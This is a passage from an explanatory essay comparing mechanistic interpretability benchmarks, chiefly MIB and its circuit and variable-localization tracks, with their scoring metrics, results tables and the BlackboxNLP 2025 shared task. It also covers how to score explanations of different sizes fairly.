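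Gupta and colleagues reply that their trained networks are more realistic. In the example they plot, the weights of one layer are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network, whereas most Tracr weights are zero. They also ran ACDC on 11 tasks and ablated the parts it rejected. The effect on accuracy in the InterpBench networks tracked the effect in ordinarily trained networks more closely than the effect in the Tracr networks did. This is decent evidence, but the ordinary networks were small transformers trained on the same toy tasks. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that each of their models runs only one algorithm, while a language model runs many. They didn't test sparse autoencoders, because such small networks have too few features for the results to mean much.

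The benchmark by Méloux and colleagues is even further from language models. It has only one transformer, whose explanation includes only input numbers and output ranks, with no internal variables, so that case tests nothing about the inside of a network. Méloux and colleagues chose the ten systems for variety and concede that others could dispute the choice of systems, explanations and failures. They suggest that future versions accept outside contributions and perhaps use blind evaluation. They also note that the CAE takes the alignment map as given and doesn't rule out maps flexible enough to make a bad explanation pass.

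Gupta and colleagues also reply that InterpBench works as a "worst-case analysis", because a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network with one task won't find it in a frontier language model. I find this only partly convincing, because it assumes that the artificial networks are easier in every way that matters, and they may not be. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection. They suggest that this could explain why subnetwork probing and plain edge attribution patching did badly. If so, part of the ranking reflects how they built the networks. Small gradients can't be the full explanation, though, because the refined version of attribution patching also uses gradients and did well. Lindner and colleagues likewise acknowledge that some methods might depend on properties that real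 models have and compiled ones lack.

Mueller and colleagues found a case where the two kinds of evidence conflict. They trained a network to follow a known IOI circuit and tested a range of methods on it. Exact edge patching, which measures the effect of each connection directly instead of estimating it, had an AUROC of 0.28, worse than the 0.44 they got from random scores. On the same task in GPT-2, it scored best of all the methods on a measure based on faithfulness. They suggest that they may have used too few examples, since the method is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many are removed together. This is only one network, but requiring methods to do well on it would have ruled out the one that scored best on GPT-2. Ruling it out could still have been correct if the GPT-2 score was misleading.

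## How do existing benchmarks compare methods on trained language models?

The broadest comparison of interpretability methods on ordinary language models is MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in July 2025. Earlier benchmarks were narrower. For example, CausalGym covers only linguistic tasks, and SAEBench covers only sparse autoencoders. MIB has two tracks. In the circuit localization track, a method has to find the connections that a language model uses for a task. In the causal variable localization track, the task comes with a high-level model, and the method has to find where the network stores one of that model's variables, such as the carry in two-digit addition.

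MIB ranks methods on ordinary language models by the effects of interventions. It has a correct answer to compare against only for the small network that Mueller and colleagues trained to follow a known IOI circuit.

### Tasks, models and test sets

| Task | Example | Models in the circuit track |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
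| Arithmetic | "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" | Llama |
| Multiple-choice question answering (MCQA) | A box is brown. What color is it? Gray, black, white and brown are options A to D. | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), Easy | A school science question, such as how a tiger gets its stripes | Gemma, Llama |
| ARC, Challenge | A harder question of the same kind | Llama |

Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had already studied them heavily, and MCQA and ARC because these had not been studied heavily. If everyone works on the same few tasks, a method can improve on those tasks without improving in general. The MCQA questions contain their own answers, so they test only whether a model can match an answer to its letter. ARC questions also require some knowledge of science.

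The benchmark leaves out many model-task pairs because it makes little sense to ask how a model performs a task it can't perform. GPT-2 does well on IOI but gets only 6% of the MCQA questions right and none of the additions. The circuit track also leaves Gemma and Qwen out of arithmetic because they split numbers into single digits. These exclusions leave eleven model-task pairs.

Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, which supply the replacement values for interventions. Teams that chose their own counterfactuals could end up measuring different things. For an IOI sentence, the circuit track changes the giver, so "John gave an apple to" becomes "Mary gave an apple to" and the right answer changes from Mary to John. Arithmetic counterfactuals use different numbers, and multiple-choice counterfactuals reorder the options or change their letters.

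Each task has a training set for finding circuits or variables, a validation set for tuning, and two test sets. Anyone can download the public test set. The organizers keep the private one, and entrants upload their circuits or featurizers for scoring. The private IOI sentences use names, objects, places and templates that don't appear in the public data. The test sets range from 50 questions for MCQA to 1,188 for ARC Easy.

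### Scoring circuits of every size

MIB builds each method's circuits at ten sizes, containing 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the network's connections, and measures the faithfulness of each circuit so that no single cutoff decides the ranking. For methods that select whole components or neurons, MIB converts the selections into connections so that their circuits can be measured on the same scale.

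Faithfulness here is the ratio f defined earlier, except that the replacement values come from the counterfactual prompt. The fully ablated network should therefore behave as the full network does on that prompt, giving John a higher probability than Mary, while the full network on the original prompt gives Mary the higher probability. If the two differences are equally large, a circuit with f = 0.5 gives both names the same probability.

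Mueller and colleagues define two scores from the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and zero is best:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here Cₖ is the circuit that contains a fraction k of the connections, with k from 0 to 1. A method does well on CPR if it finds the parts that help with the task, and on CMD if it matches the full network, including the parts that hurt performance. For CPR, Mueller and colleagues build each circuit from the connections with the highest importance scores, and for CMD from those with the largest scores, positive or negative.

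Because the curve has only ten points, the areas are estimated by the trapezoidal rule. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) writes the rule as a sum over the nine gaps between neighboring sizes, each contributing its width times the average height at its two ends.

A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the entire network has a CMD of 0.749. The distance |1 − f| is 1 at every circuit size from 0.1% to 50%, which contributes 0.499 × 1 = 0.499. Between 50% and 100%, the distance falls from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5, which contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Random circuits behave roughly like this, since random importance scores get a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 on MIB's language models.

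If the circuits recover nothing up to 5% and everything from 10% up, the sizes up to 5% contribute 0.049 to the CMD and the step from 5% to 10% contributes 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Larger sizes contribute nothing, so the CMD is 0.074. The table adds a third case, in which the circuits overshoot.

| Faithfulness of the circuits | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 up to 50%, then 1 at full size | 0.250 | 0.749 |
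| 0 up to 5%, then 1 from 10% up | 0.925 | 0.074 |
| 0 up to 5%, then 2 from 10% to 50%, then 1 at full size | 1.600 | 0.749 |

By CPR the overshooting method is the best of the three, while by CMD it is no better than random.

In the second row, a method that finds a perfect circuit at 1% of the connections, after failing at 0.5%, has a CMD of 0.0065. Needing ten times as many connections raises the CMD by only about 0.07, on a scale where random circuits score 0.75. The range from 50% to 100% makes up half of the total width, and everything below 10% makes up a tenth. The scores therefore depend little on small circuits, although people who want to read a circuit mostly care about those.

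### Which circuit methods did best

Exact edge patching is too slow for large models because it needs a separate run for every connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the slope of the logit difference with respect to that activation.

Attribution patching's estimate is poor where the slope changes. Suppose the logit difference equals a², where the activation a is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the counterfactual. Patching lowers the logit difference from 9 to 1, a fall of 8. The slope at a = 3 is 6, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 6 × 2 = 12. The average slope between 1 and 3 is 4, which gives the correct 8. Integrated gradients (IG) approximates this average by taking the slope at several points between the two inputs. EAP-IG-inputs interpolates between the two prompts' input embeddings, while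 EAP-IG-activations interpolates between their activations at each layer.

MIB also includes two quite different methods. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns which connections it can remove while preserving the model's behavior. Information flow routes involve no intervention and keep a connection if one component's output closely resembles the next component's input. The table gives CMD on the public test set for five of the eleven pairs.

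| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Llama, arithmetic | Gemma, MCQA | Llama, ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
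| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |
| Node attribution patching with IG | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The gaps in the table are mostly due to limits on running time and memory. Mueller and colleagues left out runs that would take over a week, and for the larger models UGS needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte graphics card has.

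They conclude that EAP-IG-inputs is the best method overall, on both CMD and CPR. Its lead over plain EAP is narrow on the public test set, where its CMD averages 0.068 over the eleven model-task pairs, against 0.075 for plain EAP. Without one pair, Qwen on IOI, plain EAP would be slightly ahead. On the private test set the lead is wider, 0.068 against 0.092, and doesn't depend on any single pair. The larger differences in the table are much more reliable. Attribution at the level of connections clearly beats attribution at the level of nodes, and both usually beat random scores by a wide margin.

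The comparison between types of ablation is less informative. Circuits found with counterfactual values scored better than circuits found with mean values, but Mueller and colleagues point out that this is expected, because the benchmark also tests every circuit with counterfactual values. The result doesn't show that mean ablation is worse for other purposes.

The methods rank somewhat differently on CPR. Node attribution patching with integrated gradients has the highest CPR for MCQA on both Gemma (1.71) and Llama (1.87), although its CMD is poor on both. EAP-IG-inputs reaches a CPR of 3.20 for IOI on Gemma, which means that, averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits recover more than three times the gap between the fully ablated network and the full one. CPR has no upper limit, so a few scores like this could dominate an average. To reduce this effect, the leaderboard also passes each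 score through a sigmoid, a function that compresses large values, before averaging. A CPR of 3.20 then counts as 0.96 and a CPR of 1 as 0.73.

### Locating a known variable

In the second track, an entry has a place in the network, an invertible featurizer, and a list of features that are supposed to hold the variable. The score is usually interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), measured only on prompts that the model answers correctly without intervention.

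For multiple-choice questions, the high-level model finds the position of the right option, then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base question offers gray, black, white and pink as A, B, C and D, and the right answer is pink, so the model should output D. The counterfactual question offers gray, black, pink and white as E, Z, F and L, and the right answer is F. If we replace only the position with the counterfactual's, the model should output C, the third letter in the base question. If we replace only the answer letter, it should output F. A test can tell the two variables apart because the counterfactual changes both the position and the letters.

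Mueller and colleagues compare five ways of choosing features. The simplest, the full-vector baseline, has no featurizer and swaps the entire activation vector. Three others learn a mask that selects which features to swap, and they train it to maximize the match with the high-level model. One selects from neurons (single coordinates of the vector), another from principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and the third from the features of a sparse autoencoder. The fifth method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns new directions for the variable being studied.

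DAS usually did best. On MCQA, its IIA for the position variable, averaged over layers, was 77% on both Gemma and Llama, compared with 63% and 66% for masked neurons. This is unsurprising, because DAS is the only one of the five methods that uses the high-level model to build its features. But the result suggests that the variables lie along directions that aren't aligned with single neurons.

The IOI variables are scored differently, by the mean squared error between the language model's logit difference and the one a high-level model predicts. The prediction is 0.069 + 2.018 × position + 0.687 × name, where each variable is 1 if the subject's position or name is unchanged and −1 if it is inverted. This gives 2.77 without an intervention, 1.40 with the name inverted, and −1.26 with the position inverted. DAS has the lowest error, 2.20 for position and 2.08 for name, compared with 2.45 and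 2.82 for swapping whole heads.

Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that a method can separate the two signals, but the evidence is fairly weak for the name signal. A mean squared error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.44, slightly more than the 1.37 by which inverting the name is supposed to change the output. Much of that error may be ordinary variation between sentences, which no choice of features would remove.

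### RAVEL and the result on sparse autoencoders

RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a method can change one fact about something without changing the others. MIB includes RAVEL's section on cities, where the variables are a city's continent, country and language. The prompt "Paris is on the continent of" should produce "Europe". If we replace the continent features with those from a run on Tokyo, the model should answer "Asia". After the same swap, the model should still answer "French" when the prompt asks about the language of Paris.

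Half of the base prompts ask about the attribute that the intervention targets, and half ask about another. A method that replaces everything about the city passes on the first half and fails on the second, while a swap with no effect does the reverse. Both score about 50%, or somewhat more because two cities can share a continent or a language. Half of the counterfactual prompts ask about a different attribute, and the others are Wikipedia sentences that mention the city.

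The table gives the average IIA over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Model and variable | DAS | Masked neurons | Masked principal components | Masked sparse-autoencoder features | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Gemma, country | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Gemma, language | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
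| Llama, continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Llama, country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Llama, language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

DAS separates the continent reasonably well. The country is harder, and in an average layer even DAS is only a little above 50%.

The result that attracted the most attention is that sparse autoencoder features rarely isolated a variable better than raw neurons, even though researchers train sparse autoencoders to produce interpretable features. MIB tested them on sixteen combinations of model and variable. When scores were averaged over layers, they never beat masked neurons and tied only once, on Gemma's carry variable. At the best layer, they were ahead twice, by one point each time, on Gemma's continent and language variables. On multiple-choice questions, they were often more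 than ten points behind. Mueller and colleagues note that AxBench, a benchmark for steering models, also found that sparse autoencoders performed poorly against simple baselines.

Part of this gap may come from how MIB handles an autoencoder's reconstruction error. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector imperfectly, and after each swap MIB adds back the error from the base input. Any information about the variable in that error is therefore not swapped, even if the mask selects every feature. Masked neurons do not have this limit. The results for the answer-letter variable fit this explanation. Masked neurons reach 99% or 100% at their best layer on both Gemma and Llama, while sparse-autoencoder features reach between 89% and 99%.

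Either way, the track measures how well a method locates the variable, and these autoencoders did worse. But people chose all of the variables in advance. Sparse autoencoders are often used to look for concepts that nobody has proposed yet, and MIB doesn't test how well they do this.

### High scores that are easy and low scores that are ambiguous

Swapping the full vector scores 100% at its best layer for the answer-letter variable, on both ARC Easy and MCQA, in both Gemma and Llama. By that layer the network has presumably computed its answer, and the vector at the last token carries it to the output, so replacing the whole vector makes the model give the counterfactual's answer, as the high-level model predicts. This result correctly shows that the answer is in that vector, but it doesn't show whether a featurizer can isolate it. DAS reaches only 94% at its best layer for this variable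 on ARC Easy in Gemma, so a ranking by best layer would put it below a method with no featurizer.

Averaging over layers separates the methods better. For the same variable, DAS averages 88% and the full vector 63%. But a variable doesn't have to exist in every layer. Mueller and colleagues find the position variable in earlier layers and the answer letter in later ones, as their high-level model predicts. Even a perfect method would then miss each variable in some layers, so nobody knows what average it would get.

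Low scores are harder to interpret. For the carry variable, DAS averages 56% on Gemma and 54% on Llama, and its best layers score 69% and 65%. Features that encode the whole sum pass the half of the tests that pair sums like 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, so they would score about 50% without isolating the carry, which is not far below the best DAS results.

One possible reason is that DAS is too weak. It looks for linear directions, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the carry might be stored in a non-linear form. Another possible reason is that the hypothesis is false and these models don't add by carrying a one. Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm. An IIA of 56% fits both explanations, and the benchmark can't be used to distinguish them because it tests the method and the hypothesis together.

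The benchmark's history gives some reason to suspect the methods or the setup. In the MIB preprint, DAS scored 31% on Gemma's carry variable and 35% at its best layer, below all three masking methods. The published version reports 56% and 69% and ranks DAS first. The model and the hypothesis were the same, so the improvement must come from how the researchers ran the test. Rejecting the hypothesis because of the 31% would have been premature, although 56% hardly confirms it.

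### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analyzing neural language models, turned MIB into a competition in 2025. The rules in BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) let teams submit to the leaderboard twice a week from May 14 to August 1, so a team could have received private test scores about 22 times. Teams didn't have to cover every model and task.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams submitted eight circuit methods and one team submitted two methods for locating variables. The field was even smaller than these counts suggest, because eight of the variable team's nine members were also on one of the circuit teams, and another circuit team included two of the competition's organizers.

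*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways of combining existing methods. The parallel ensemble averages the importance scores from EAP and its two integrated-gradient versions. The sequential ensemble starts from the EAP-IG-inputs scores and refines them with edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections to keep. The hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

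Nikankin and colleagues improved how circuits are built from connection scores. They noticed that a connection's score can be positive on some training examples and negative on others, so they recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped connections whose sign kept changing. They also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for the connections with the highest positive scores, and replaced the usual greedy selection with an optimization procedure. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections.

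The table gives CPR followed by CMD on the three pairs that the ensemble team entered.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 / 0.02 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.07 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
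| Edge filtering and selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |

The hybrid ensemble has the highest CPR on all three pairs, though it ties with the parallel ensemble on one. Edge selection has the lowest CMD for IOI on Qwen and ties for the lowest on GPT-2. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner" and that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

A method's performance also depends on the model. Path scoring did well on IOI with GPT-2, with a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02, but its CMD on the same task was 0.57 with Qwen. Edge selection's CMD was usually within 0.01 of the baseline's, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama it was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the baseline.

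The ensembles mostly improve CPR. Mondorf and colleagues report that the hybrid raised the average CPR on the private test set from 1.59 to 1.83, while the average CMD stayed at 0.03. Their tuning may help explain this, because they chose the settings for edge pruning by minimizing CMD minus CPR on the validation set. CMD was already close to its minimum and CPR has no maximum, so most of the room for improvement was in CPR.

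The baseline scores are also somewhat uncertain. The organizers scored the new entries on the private test set, but the baseline scores in their tables match those that Mueller and colleagues published for the public one. For MCQA on Qwen, Mondorf and colleagues report a private CPR of 1.15 for EAP-IG-inputs, while the published MIB paper reports 1.61. If 1.61 is right, this older baseline beats every new entry for that task and model. Mondorf and colleagues also warn that they couldn't exactly reproduce the baselines on the public test set. Discrepancies of this size wouldn't erase the larger CPR gains on IOI, but they might erase a CMD improvement of 0.01.

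### New circuit methods in 2026

The leaderboard stayed open after the workshop, and several papers from 2026 use MIB to evaluate new circuit methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests an attribution method called RelP on Llama, where it had the best CMD on three of the five tasks and the second-best on the other two. The scores for the older methods come from the original MIB paper, so the comparison relies on the two setups matching. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a method based on the geometry of answer tokens has CPR and CMD close to those of EAP and EAP-IG.

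CMD and CPR still rank methods differently. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own method, JuntaLearner, with another recent one, Matryoshka Attribution. On MIB's public test set, JuntaLearner is ahead on CMD and Matryoshka Attribution is ahead on CPR. Most of the CPR lead comes from overshoot, the part of the curve above f = 1, so it isn't evidence that Matryoshka Attribution's circuits behave more like the full model. A researcher looking for components that push the model toward the right answer might still want that method.

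### The warning about non-linear featurizers

Hirlimann and colleagues entered the only two methods in the variable track, both extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a tanh function, which maps every value to between −1 and 1. The other does the same and adds a small neural network. The organizers call the first "orthogonal" and the second "non-linear", although both contain a non-linear step.

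On Llama's RAVEL variables, the orthogonal method averaged 84% for continent, 70% for country and 72% for language, compared with 75%, 58% and 63% for DAS. The non-linear method scored almost the same as the orthogonal one. On multiple-choice questions, the improvements over DAS were at most four points.

Arad and colleagues want further checks before anyone concludes from these results that the network uses these variables. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that a sufficiently flexible featurizer can find almost any variable, even one the network doesn't use. Such a featurizer may have learned the variable from the training pairs rather than found it in the network. Probes have a similar weakness, since a powerful enough classifier can memorize its task.

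It is less clear how far the warning applies to these two entries. According to Arad and colleagues, the extra neural network operates only during training. If the final featurizer they tested was close to an ordinary rotation, it was much less able to produce a variable that wasn't in the model. The carry results also suggest that it was limited. On Llama, the orthogonal method averaged 53% for the carry, with 65% at its best layer, almost exactly the same as DAS. A featurizer that could produce any variable should have done much better. However, this evidence covers only the simpler of the two methods, because the team submitted no carry result for the other.

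## How can explanations at different levels of detail be scored fairly?

Everyone who enters MIB's variable track has the same task, which is to find where the network stores a variable that the organizers chose. Explanations elsewhere are rarely so easy to compare. For indirect object identification (IOI), Wang and colleagues named 26 attention heads, the pencil-and-paper algorithm has three lines, and an explanation based on sparse autoencoders might list hundreds of features.

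The algorithm has the fewest parts, but a line of an algorithm is hardly the same kind of part as an attention head. The algorithm also describes what the network computes without locating the computation, while a bare list of heads gives only locations. Ablating head 9.9 therefore tests the list but not the algorithm. Replacing the subject's position with its value from another sentence tests the algorithm, but the list alone doesn't predict the result.

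### Converting everything to connections

Mueller and colleagues handle differences in size by converting every circuit into connections. Their weighted edge count is

|C| = sum over connections (u, v) in C of (neurons of u in the circuit) / (all neurons of u)

Here u is the component that sends the signal, v is the component that receives it, and a neuron is a single coordinate of u's output vector. Dividing the sum by the number of connections in the network gives the circuit's size as a percentage.

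For a component with 10 outgoing connections and 768 neurons, including the whole component counts as 10 × 768/768 = 10, and including one of its connections counts as 1. Including 192 of its neurons, with all 10 connections, counts as 10 × 192/768 = 2.5.

Suppose only two of the ten connections matter for the task. A method that selects connections can keep those two and count only 2 towards the circuit's size, while a method that selects components has to count all ten or leave the component out. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that component-level circuits "simply cannot be as sparse as edge circuits", and suggest that this is probably why component-level circuits score poorly.

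The effect is much larger in GPT-2 small. Researchers usually draw it as a graph of 32,491 connections, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. A head in layer 9 can send its output to three inputs on each of the 24 heads in layers 10 and 11, to three MLP blocks and to the logits, which makes 24 × 3 + 3 + 1 = 76 connections. Head 9.9, one of the name movers, affects the output mainly through one of these, the direct path to the logits. MIB's smallest circuits contain 0.1% of the connections, or 32, so a component-level circuit of that size cannot include head 9.9 and its 76 connections. A connection-level circuit can include the direct path and 31 others.

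Earlier heads add even more connections to the count, because more of the network lies downstream of them. A head in layer 0 has 409 outgoing connections, while a head in the last layer has two. By this count, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit account for about 3,640 connections, or 11% of those in the network.

When researchers test a component-level circuit, they leave all of its outgoing connections working, so the count correctly reflects how many the circuit uses. But it is a poor guide to how much a person has to read. In the first example, the whole component is one item to look up, while the 192 neurons are 192 items, even though the neurons' connection count is a quarter of the component's.

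It is also unclear how to extend the count to other units. If the formula used sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, fifty features from a list of 32,000 would count for half as much as fifty from a list of 16,000. The formula also can't count a step in an algorithm until someone assigns that step to a place in the network.

### Comparing whole curves

Plotting faithfulness against circuit size, as MIB does for its CPR and CMD scores, means evaluators don't have to pick one size arbitrarily, but they still have to choose how to measure size.

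Suppose a component-level method ranked the 26 IOI heads first, and its circuits recovered no performance until they contained all 26. The heads account for 11% of the connections, so they wouldn't fit into MIB's 10% circuit, and faithfulness would reach 1 only at the next size, 20%. The CMD would be 0.099 + 0.05 = 0.149, compared with 0.0065 for a connection-level method that succeeds at 1%. On IOI in GPT-2, node attribution patching with integrated gradients had a CMD more than 0.2 higher than the corresponding connection-level methods. Converting components to connections could account for a good part of that gap, but this is a rough estimate because real circuits recover some performance before they are complete.

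A more cautious approach is to draw the curves twice, once against the number of connections and once against the number of parts a reader has to look up. If one method is ahead on both, its lead probably isn't due to the choice of unit.

### Testing a circuit in the wrong unit

The faithfulness score also depends on which connections researchers keep during the test. In edge-level evaluation, they keep only the connections the method selected and ablate the rest. In source-level evaluation, they keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) observe that most circuit studies use the more permissive source-level test. They measured how much difference this choice makes while investigating whether circuits that look different also work differently.

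In their copying task, each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again, after which the model should produce the target. They sorted the words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text of Pythia, a family of open language models. Each band was one condition, and a fifth condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. The bands used only lowercase words and had matching word lengths. They ran the circuit-finding method ACDC three times in each condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

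In the largest model, the circuits ACDC found differed almost as much between repeated runs within one band as they did between bands. Two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. This variation between runs may be part of why the circuits look specialized when judged by their connections. Only 15% of all the connections that ACDC selected in the largest model appeared in every condition, compared with 66% in the smallest.

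Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the connections that ACDC had found in only one condition, added them to the core shared by all five, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the condition where ACDC had found the connections and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. The gain on the other conditions was 97% of the gain on the original condition in the largest model and 81% in the smallest, so the supposedly specialized connections helped almost equally in all conditions.

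Interchange interventions led to the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced activations from one band with activations from another, the four larger models produced the inserted example's target at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Success rates for swaps within a band were within 0.4 points of those for swaps between bands.

One result fits specialization better. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% of the more common words right, but circuits from the two common bands got only 71.7% of the rarer words right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the somewhat larger size of the rare-word circuits. It mostly reversed in a replication on subject-verb agreement, where the rare-word circuits weren't systematically larger. To check that their tests can detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers on a task with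 two rules, confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. The evidence against specialization is fairly strong for these tasks, though it doesn't cover differences between individual features or token positions.

The shared core's accuracy depends heavily on whether it is tested at edge level or source level. In the largest model, it got about 12% of the prompts right at edge level and about 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. The core is only a fragment of each circuit. Complete circuits in the largest model already averaged 88% at edge level, so source-level evaluation could raise their average accuracy by at most 12 points.

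A comparison is unfair if it counts only the selected connections as the circuit's size but tests faithfulness at source level, because this pairs the size of one circuit with the performance of a much larger one. Source-level evaluation can still be used if the size includes every connection the test leaves working, which is how MIB treats component-level circuits.

The same experiments also complicate MIB's ranking, in which a version of EAP-IG is the best method overall. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits with the same number of connections as ACDC's got 2% to 15% of the prompts right, while ACDC's got 88% to 96%. The results probably conflict partly because the tasks and metrics differ, and partly because the ACDC circuits contained only about 3% to 12% of the network's connections, a range that has little weight in CMD.

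### Measuring explanations in bits

Another option is to measure the length of every explanation in bits. According to the minimum description length principle, a standard idea in statistics, the best explanation E of some data D minimizes

total length = L(E) + L(D | E)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, and the second is the number needed to correct its errors. A more detailed explanation takes more bits to state but fewer to correct.

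Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) apply this principle to sparse autoencoders in *Interpretability as Compression*, treating an autoencoder as a lossy code for activations. An activation vector in GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, which take 6,144 bits at 8 bits each. If an autoencoder with 24,576 features represents the vector with 50 of them, each feature takes log₂ 24,576 ≈ 14.6 bits to identify and another 8 bits for its value, so the vector requires 50 × 22.6 ≈ 1,130 bits.

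The receiver also needs the dictionary of features, which takes 24,576 × 768 × 8 ≈ 151 million bits. Using the dictionary saves about 5,000 bits per vector, so the total saving exceeds the dictionary's size after roughly 30,000 vectors. Correcting for imperfect reconstruction would raise that number.

Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that training autoencoders only for accuracy and sparsity favors extremely wide dictionaries with very few active features. In the limit, each input could have its own feature, which would explain nothing. Scoring by description length discourages this because a wider dictionary makes the description longer. In their experiment on handwritten digits, features for line segments gave shorter descriptions than features for whole memorized digits or tiny fragments.

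Description length can rank circuits in the opposite order from the weighted edge count. Specifying which 26 of GPT-2's 144 heads are in a circuit takes log₂ C(144, 26) ≈ 95 bits, where C(144, 26) is the number of ways to choose them. Specifying which 1% of the 32,491 connections are in a circuit takes about 2,600 bits. The connections therefore take about 27 times as many bits to specify as the heads, although the circuit of heads is eleven times larger by the weighted edge count.

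However, those 95 bits only identify the heads. The receiver also needs the network's weights to predict anything from the list, and anyone who has the weights can already compute every output. The three-line algorithm makes predictions without the weights. The lengths of two explanations are comparable only if both let the receiver reconstruct the same data, such as the network's outputs under a fixed set of interventions, from the same background knowledge.

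An explanation's length also depends on the language it is written in. "Add the digits and carry the one" is short for someone who learned addition at school, but the same procedure takes much longer to describe as matrix multiplications. In theory, switching between general-purpose programming languages changes description lengths by no more than a constant, but for a three-line algorithm that constant could be larger than the length of the algorithm itself.

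### Scoring only shared predictions

Researchers could also ignore the size of explanations and compare only their predictions. MIB's variable track does this because Mueller and colleagues consider the right unit of explanation an open question. They make the same swaps for every kind of feature and check only the final output.

The same experiment can also test a circuit and an algorithm if researchers connect them with an alignment map. Suppose the map places the algorithm's position variable in the S-inhibition heads. Researchers can then replace those heads' outputs with values from a sentence where the subject is in the other position. Both explanations predict that the name movers will shift toward "John".

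Explanations are hard to score fairly when they make no prediction for some interventions. Out of 100 interventions, a circuit explanation might predict the outcomes of 80 and get 68 right, while an algorithmic explanation might predict 20 and get all of them right. The algorithmic explanation is more accurate (100% against 85%), but the circuit explanation makes more than three times as many correct predictions. Reporting accuracy and coverage separately would at least show this tradeoff.

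If two explanations are tested only on interventions that both cover, there might be very few to test. The only predictions shared by a list of MLP neurons and a three-line algorithm may be about unmodified inputs, which many wrong explanations also get right. The full Causal Abstraction Error instead assumes that anything an explanation omits has no effect. That is reasonable when researchers claim to have found the whole mechanism, but it would penalize the IOI algorithm for omitting the parts of GPT-2 that handle grammar, which it was never meant to describe.

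### Keeping the criteria separate

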